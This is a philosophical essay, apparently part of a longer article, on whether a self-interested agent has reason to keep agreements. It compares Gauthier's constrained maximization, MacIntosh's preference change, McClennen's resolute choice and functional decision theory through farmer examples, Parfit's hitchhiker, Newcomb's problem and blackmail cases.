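The new test compares the first column with the last. Ben should pick the apples, because 2/3 is more than 1/3, and the 1 he could get by cheating doesn't count. Ada should mend the lane. She can foresee this, so if she is rational she cannot sincerely make the threat, and Carl gets his way.

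The test also rules out some assurances that both sides would welcome. In another of Gauthier's examples, you will help me only if I promise to help you in return, whatever happens. The exchange has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to me and a 20% chance of being worth 0, and I get 5 if we work alone. Promising and keeping my word is worth 6.4 on average. But if the exchange turns out to be worth 0, keeping my word leaves me with 0 when I could have had 5, so by the test I should break it. The most I can sincerely promise is to help you if the exchange turns out to be worth 8 to me. You would get 10 from an unconditional promise and 9 by working alone, but this promise is worth only 8 to you (an 80% chance of 10), so you refuse.

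Duncan MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, doubts that keeping a promise should be judged differently from carrying out a failed threat. Both mean giving up something you could have by changing your mind. A person who keeps a promise is at least better off for having made it. MacIntosh doesn't see why this should settle the matter, when refusing to make a threat can mean accepting a disaster that the threat would almost certainly have prevented.

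Gauthier's own remedy is to apply the test to whole policies. If I expect to make ten risky exchanges like the one above, a policy of keeping my word should bring me about 64, compared with 50 without it, so I can honour my promise in a bad year and still do better overall. Similarly, a firm can carry out a policy of retaliating against price-cutters even when a particular retaliation loses money. He excludes only "apocalyptic" threats, where failure would mean losing more than the whole policy could gain.

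I think this loses much of what the revision gained. Whether Ada should let the lane go to ruin now depends on whether she made one threat or adopted a policy of making them. The problem with the man on Parfit's beach also returns. If ignoring threats once saved his life, then even if the bomb goes off he will have lived longer than he would have without the policy, so refusing to hand over the coconut passes the test.

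### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh has a more basic objection, which he calls the reversion problem. Suppose it is rational to act on the disposition that benefits you most. Before Ada helps, Ben benefits most from being a CM, but once she has helped, he benefits most from being an SM. In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) argues that the later assessment should take precedence because it takes account of Ben's new circumstances. The principle meant to justify keeping his word then makes it rational for him to cheat, and Ada, who can foresee this, stays on her own farm. MacIntosh thinks the 1994 theory has the same problem, since Ben can do better by forming a new intention to stay at home after Ada has helped.

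Gauthier suggested in correspondence that a person whose commitments lapse in this way never had the most useful disposition, because others would see that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks Gauthier has not described a disposition that avoids the problem. If Ben's preferences stay the same, cheating still serves them best. Making the disposition irrevocable would get the apples picked, but in *Two Gauthiers?* (1989) MacIntosh argues that to do this is to have "rationally causally configured oneself to behave irrationally".

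His alternative is for Ben to change what he wants. In September, Ben has good reason to acquire a preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. Cooperating leaves him 1/3 worse off than cheating in this game, whatever Ada does, so satisfying the new preference must be worth more than 1/3 to him. If it is worth 1/2, picking her apples is worth 7/6 and cheating is still worth 1, so Ben keeps his word by maximizing in the ordinary way.

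This avoids the reversion problem because in October Ben judges by what he wants then, and he would rather keep his agreement with Ada than have the week to himself. If he dropped that preference, he would cheat her, which he no longer wants to do, so he has no reason to change back.

The drawback is that nothing constrains Ben any longer, so the Foole could accept the whole proposal. MacIntosh changes the payoffs, as Hobbes did with his sovereign, but he does it by changing Ben's preferences. Ben must start caring about something because caring would benefit him, and most people can't do that at will before harvest. If he hasn't managed it by October, MacIntosh's theory gives him no reason to pick any apples.

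### From maximizing to Pareto-optimality

In his last papers on the subject, including "Twenty-Five On" (2013), Gauthier stopped trying to derive constraint from maximization. *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013) argues from simple games. In some, each person's best reply to the others leads to a Pareto-optimal result, so nobody needs a moral rule. In games where it does not, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gauthier argues that rational people carry out an agreed plan instead of looking for their best reply. He rejects as a "dogma" the view that an act can be rational only if it maximizes.

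Both outcomes that Ben can choose between in October are Pareto-optimal, so Pareto-optimality alone would not get Ada's apples picked. Paul Hurley's review of Gauthier's 2022 collection, *Rational Deliberation*, quotes a further requirement: the theory prescribes strategies whose result is better for the parties than the result of best replies. This excludes cheating, which leaves Ada with 0 when best replies would give her 1/3, so only mutual cooperation qualifies. In games where several outcomes qualify, Gauthier adds a standard of fairness.

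Hurley thinks these late essays contain some of Gauthier's best work, and he is drawn to a comparison between morality and friendship. Someone who helps his friends only when it benefits him is not really a friend, and so misses the benefits of friendship. Gauthier says the same of people who keep their promises only when it benefits them. On this view, benefit is one of several sources of reasons. We can use it to judge whether a practice like promising is worth having, but a person inside the practice has to treat the promise itself as a reason. Hurley thinks Gauthier has not gone far enough, because he still tends to describe acts as ways of bringing about outcomes.

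The comparison describes well how trustworthy people think, but it is a much weaker answer to the Foole. Gauthier's main argument is that two people who look for best replies leave benefits unclaimed, and in 1986 he had not thought that argument was enough. It has even less force against Ben, who leaves nothing unclaimed by cheating in October. If "rational" now means doing one's part in a plan that is better for everybody, then the Foole is irrational, but he can ask why he should care about being rational in that sense. Parfit had raised this difficulty earlier, when Gauthier called "rationality" a technical term. Stipulating the meaning makes the conclusion trivial, but Gauthier had meant to correct our ordinary ideas about what we have reason to do.

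Gauthier's best defence is that the Foole's standard is also a theory. Nobody has shown that reasons must come from the effects of one act at a time, and economists' having long assumed it doesn't make it true. This is fair, but it gives neither side an advantage. In *Morals by Agreement* Gauthier had promised more than that, because he said he would give a reason to comply that the Foole would have to accept on his own terms.

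### Agreements nobody made

Ben gave Ada his word, but most moral rules don't come from an actual agreement. Gauthier wants to derive morality in general from agreement, so he asks people to follow the terms they *would* have accepted in a fair bargain.

Carlsmith objects that even if it is rational to keep the commitments you made, it doesn't follow that you should keep those you would have made. Suppose you foolishly turned down the eccentric's ten million, and your roommate now shouts "Eureka!" It would have been wise to accept the money and the disposition that came with it, but that gives you no reason to tear out your hair now. Since it would have been rational to accept countless offers, Gauthier has to explain why one imaginary bargain binds us when the others do not.

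In "Twenty-Five On", Gauthier replies that a whole society cannot actually bargain, but that it comes as close as possible to being a voluntary association by following the terms its members would have agreed on. Carlsmith finds this appealing but doubts that it gives any reason to someone who cares only about their own utility. The 1994 test doesn't give them one either, because a person who never adopted a plan has nothing to carry out. Many people want to live in a society they could have freely joined, and they may well accept Gauthier's reply, but the Foole need not share that wish.

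## Precommitment, resolute choice and functional decision theory

If Ben doubts in September that he will keep his word in October, he can make a precommitment, which removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it. Ulysses removed an option when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto their rocks. Ben could attach a penalty by leaving a deposit with a lawyer, who will hand it to Ada if he doesn't turn up to pick her apples. If losing the deposit would lower Ben's payoff by more than 1/3, cheating is worth less to him than the 2/3 he gets by helping, so he helps.

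Any SM can do this, just as he can obey Hobbes's sovereign. As Mintoff points out, the Prisoner's Dilemma excludes both kinds of precommitment, because the players can't have themselves physically restrained, as Ulysses did, or alter each other's incentives. Gauthier's agent has to help Ada with the payoffs as they stand. An agent who can do that also saves the cost of precommitting. If the lawyer's fee costs Ben 1/12, he ends up with 7/12, whereas he would have had 8/12 if Ada could simply have relied on him.

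### McClennen's three choosers

The American philosopher Edward McClennen thinks that people can often keep to a plan without binding themselves in advance. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (1988) notes that one could accept Gauthier's claim that a cooperative disposition can be rational without accepting his account of fair terms. His book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends a way of keeping to plans that he calls resolute choice. He contrasts it with two other approaches, and Ben could follow any of the three.

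A myopic chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether he will stick to it. In September Ben plans to repay Ada's help, since he can't expect to get it otherwise. In October he reconsiders his options and stays at home. If Ada believed he would repay her and helped him, he gets 1 and she gets 0. If she foresaw that he wouldn't and didn't help, they both get 1/3.

A sophisticated chooser considers only plans he expects to carry out. Ben knows he would stay at home in October, so he rules out "she helps me, then I help her". Unless he can buy a precommitment, he makes no agreement, and they each get 1/3.

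A resolute chooser makes the agreement and then picks Ada's apples because that was the plan. Both get 2/3.

Uzan-Milofsky explains that the first two choosers share a principle McClennen calls separability. At each point, they consider only the outcomes still available and ignore what came before. A sophisticated chooser adjusts his plans to fit what he will later want to do, whereas a resolute chooser makes his later choices fit the plan, though he may drop it if something unforeseen happens. Ada's having already helped doesn't count as unforeseen, since the plan depended on it. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) complains that on the standard theory a rule can only be a "maxim", and that people who follow the theory have to settle for a second-best outcome.

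McClennen therefore agrees with Gauthier that Ben should keep the agreement with the payoffs unchanged, but his argument doesn't require Ben to acquire a special disposition in September. Ben compares whole plans, chooses the best one that Ada would also accept, and carries it out. This avoids inferring that an act is rational because it comes from a useful disposition, an inference Parfit attacked. From 1993 Gauthier himself worked within McClennen's framework. Ada still has to find out whether Ben is resolute, since McClennen simply assumes that both parties are fully rational and know this about each other.

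It is harder to explain why Ben in October should care what he decided in September. According to Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers that the later self has an incentive to honour the earlier self's resolve when doing so is the best arrangement for both. That is plausible for someone who resolves every night to get up early. If he can't trust himself, he will have to pay a friend to get him out of bed, and he will be poorer on every later morning. But Ben deals with Ada only once. By October he has his apples and has saved a lawyer's fee, and he keeps both whether or not he helps her.

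Uzan-Milofsky concludes that sophistication is always the better strategy. This goes too far, because a sophisticated Ben who can't find a lawyer loses half his crop. But she is right that once the benefit is secure, a past resolution gives no further reason to someone who doesn't already treat his resolutions as reasons.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives Ben a reason that still applies in October. *Functional Decision Theory* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2017) introduces the theory with several puzzles about prediction, and the closest to Ben's situation comes from Parfit. You are dying in the desert. A driver offers to take you to the city if you pay her $1,000 when you get there. She can't make you pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether you are lying. Being rescued is worth $1,000,000 to you. Once you are in the city, should you pay?

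The driver is in Ada's position and you are in Ben's. She moves first, but only if she predicts that you will do your part. By the time your turn comes, you already have what you wanted.

Let *a* be the chance that she predicts correctly, whatever you are going to do. Measured from being left to die, the two policies are worth:

- Paying: *a* × 999,000
- Not paying: (1 − *a*) × 1,000,000

Paying is the better policy when *a* exceeds 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.5003. A driver who does very slightly better than tossing a coin is good enough. If Ada likewise helps only when she predicts that Ben will help her, his policies are worth:

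- Helping: 1/3 + *a*/3
- Cheating: 1/3 + 2(1 − *a*)/3

Helping is better when *a* exceeds 2/3. Ben needs a more perceptive partner than the hitchhiker does because keeping his word means giving up half of what Ada's help is worth, while the hitchhiker pays a thousandth of what the rescue is worth. If people recognize cooperators and defectors equally well, the pooled result of the half-hour conversations described earlier corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.6. At that accuracy, honesty would be the better policy for the hitchhiker but not for Ben.

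### How three theories treat the second move

These calculations compare policies before the driver or Ada has decided anything. Whether they bear on what Ben should do afterwards depends on what he ought to hold fixed when he imagines acting differently. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory (EDT) by how good the news of that act would be. FDT evaluates the possible outputs of one's decision procedure.

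Write *V* for utility, *x* for what Ben has observed (that Ada helped him), and "do" for changing one thing together with whatever depends on it, while leaving everything else alone. In simplified form, each theory recommends whichever option makes the following expected value highest:

- EDT: E(*V* | act, *x*)
- CDT: E(*V* | do(act), *x*)
- FDT: E(*V* | do(the output of my procedure on observing *x*))

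Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the last line with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but you can't sensibly imagine one correctly showing a different answer while the other still shows 7336. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. If Ada made her prediction by working through how Ben would reason, then her prediction in September and his choice in October depend on the same procedure. When Ben imagines staying at home, he should imagine that procedure giving "stay at home" in Ada's head as well, in which case she would probably never have come.

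If Ada predicts with 90% accuracy, Ben's options in October look like this.

| | Help Ada | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | 0.67 | 1 |
| **EDT** | 0.67 | 1 |
| **FDT** | 0.63 | 0.40 |

EDT agrees with CDT here because Ben already knows that Ada helped, so staying at home would give him no new evidence about it. If they had to choose at the same time, and Ben knew that Ada reasoned exactly as he did, EDT would also favour cooperating. Under FDT, Ben uses Ada's help to identify which output he is choosing, namely the one for the case in which she has helped, rather than adding it to the facts he takes for granted. He doesn't have to think that he can change the past, and Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that no signal travels backwards in time.

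They also argue from precommitment. Followers of CDT and EDT would gladly bind themselves to pay the driver if they could. If it is rational to bind yourself to do something, they say, it should be rational to behave as though you had. By itself, this argument is no better than the inference Parfit rejected. FDT adds the claim that Ada's help depended, in the relevant sense, on what Ben is deciding now.

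### FDT is not constrained maximization

Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's 1994 paper among the forerunners of functional decision theory. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) also thinks the theory closely resembles the view in *Morals by Agreement*. He says so in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report for a philosophy journal. The two views agree about Ben as long as Ada helped him because she correctly predicted that he would help her.

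Now suppose that Ada helps all her neighbours at harvest and would have helped Ben whatever she expected of him. A CM helps her in return. If Ben follows FDT, he stays at home and gets 1, because her help didn't depend on any prediction of his choice. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would do the same in this case.

Ben's reason to help also disappears if Ada trusted him because his father was honest, or because people from his village usually keep their promises. William MacAskill (2019) makes this point about Newcomb's problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if and only if she expects you to leave a visible thousand behind. If the box is transparent, the puzzle has the same structure as the hitchhiker's. MacAskill imagines a predictor who has only noticed that Scots tend to leave the thousand and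 the English tend to take it. She isn't modelling anyone's reasoning, so on the most natural reading of FDT you should take the thousand. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the theory's motivation.

A defender of FDT can accept that verdict, since a Scot who takes the thousand doesn't become English. But this reply weakens FDT's case for keeping promises. Ada probably formed her opinion of Ben from his manner, his record, what she knows of his family and some guesswork about how he thinks. Only the guesswork plausibly depends on his decision procedure. MacAskill objects that there is no sharp line between modelling someone's reasoning and relying on a correlated sign, so a tiny change in how Ada judged Ben could reverse what he ought to do. He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator that puts a minus sign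 before every positive answer might be computing something different, or the sign might mean "positive".

Schwarz raises a related difficulty. If Ben's procedure answers "help", then supposing that it answers "stay at home" is supposing a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows in ordinary logic. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what depends on what, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The theory remains in dispute. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) assumes that predictor and chooser depend on the same procedure, and infers that one should leave the thousand. The conclusion follows, but in Ada's case the assumption is what is in doubt. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), argues that the theory is too underspecified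 to give any real recommendations.

Radford Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, and that the simulated person could not tell that he was not the real one. If Ada had simulated Ben, he would have to allow that he might be the simulation, in which case his choice would cause her to help. CDT could then recommend that he help too. But Neal also shows how someone with ordinary statistical information could predict well enough to create a Newcomb problem, and he thinks one should take both boxes in that case. Ada is an ordinary predictor, so the simulation argument does not help her.

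### Bombs and blackmail

In his best-known objection to FDT, MacAskill grants that there is a reliable predictor. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs you $100. Taking Left is free, but if it holds a bomb you will burn to death. A long-dead predictor put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times, and she has left a note telling you that the bomb is there. According to FDT, you should take Left, because if your decision procedure selected Left, she would almost certainly have left that box empty.

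MacAskill argues that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when you know for certain what each option will bring, you should choose the one that brings the most. But Ben also knows in October what each option will bring, so by this principle he should cheat. Anyone who thinks Ben has a reason to help Ada must reject the principle, so it can't settle the argument with the Foole. One can also reject it without having to take Left. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, for example, Ben should help Ada, but you may take Right.

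FDT's defenders reply that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that held before the prediction. By those probabilities, taking Left saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion. MacAskill attributes this standard to the decision theorist Abram Demski and offers a counterexample. If you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since learned that you prefer hummus, the earlier probabilities seem to favour avocado. A good reply beneath MacAskill's post points out that the best policy, even by the earlier probabilities, is to eat whichever you turn out to like. Judging by earlier probabilities therefore lets you act on what you learn, and it leads to odd results only when someone else acts on a prediction of how you will respond.

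Blackmail is such a case. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer can do you $1,000,000 of damage unless you pay $1,000, and she tries it only if she predicts that you will pay. Suppose that 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. Someone with a policy of refusing then loses $900 on average, and someone with a policy of paying loses $1,000. So on FDT you should refuse, even after she has blackmailed you. Schwarz imagines a case in which paying $1 would save you from ruin, and calls the advice to refuse "insane". He argues that you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

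He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises, and the usual appeal to results doesn't settle the dispute. Once two people are in the same situation, the one who follows CDT does at least as well as the one who follows FDT, but those who follow FDT tend to get into better situations. SMs and CMs differed in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT wins in "fair" problems, where outcomes depend only on how one behaves in the dilemma at hand, but concede that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Arvid Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors often say one theory outperforms another without saying how they measure performance. He proposes imposing each theory on a whole population and comparing the results. This is a reasonable way to decide what to teach children, but Ben could agree that everyone should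 learn to keep promises and still ask why he should keep this one.

Some recent defenders no longer insist that Ben would be irrational to defect. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) suggests that people should commit themselves now to doing whatever it would have been good to precommit to. It presents this as loyalty to one's past self, and allows that the resulting acts may be irrational. MacAskill, who argues for the other side, proposes something similar. He says we can use CDT to evaluate both acts and characters, and conclude that defecting is the right act although a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Both proposals are close to Parfit's view, and neither gives Ben the reason to comply that Gauthier was looking for.

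### Which earlier standpoint?

If we judge Ben's policy from before Ada's decision, we have to say how long before. In this case September seems the obvious choice, because that is when they made their agreement, but FDT also applies to cases without an actual agreement, where there is no such date to use.

Suppose a hailstorm destroys Ada's crop and spares Ben's, and they never discussed sharing. A whole crop is worth 10 to either of them, half a crop 7, and nothing 0. Each would share if and only if they predicted that the other would. If they evaluate their policies from a time when hail seemed equally likely to hit either farm, sharing has an expected value of 7 and keeping everything has an expected value of 5. But suppose Ben learned as a boy that hail never reaches his side of the valley. If he evaluates the policies from any time after that, he loses 3 by sharing whenever a storm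 comes and never gains anything.

FDT recommends sharing only if Ben uses probabilities that leave out what he learned as a boy, and the theory has no rule for whether he should use them. If he uses probabilities from even earlier, before he knew which farm he would inherit, he will follow rules that suit everyone in the valley. A moralist might welcome that result, but someone who cares only about his own utility will ask why he should reason as if he didn't know what he now knows.

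McClennen and the later Gauthier avoid this difficulty because, on their accounts, a person adopts a plan at a particular time. Ben adopted his in September, when he knew which farm was his and whose apples would ripen first. The drawback is that their accounts give him no reason to share his apples after the hail, since he and Ada never planned for it.
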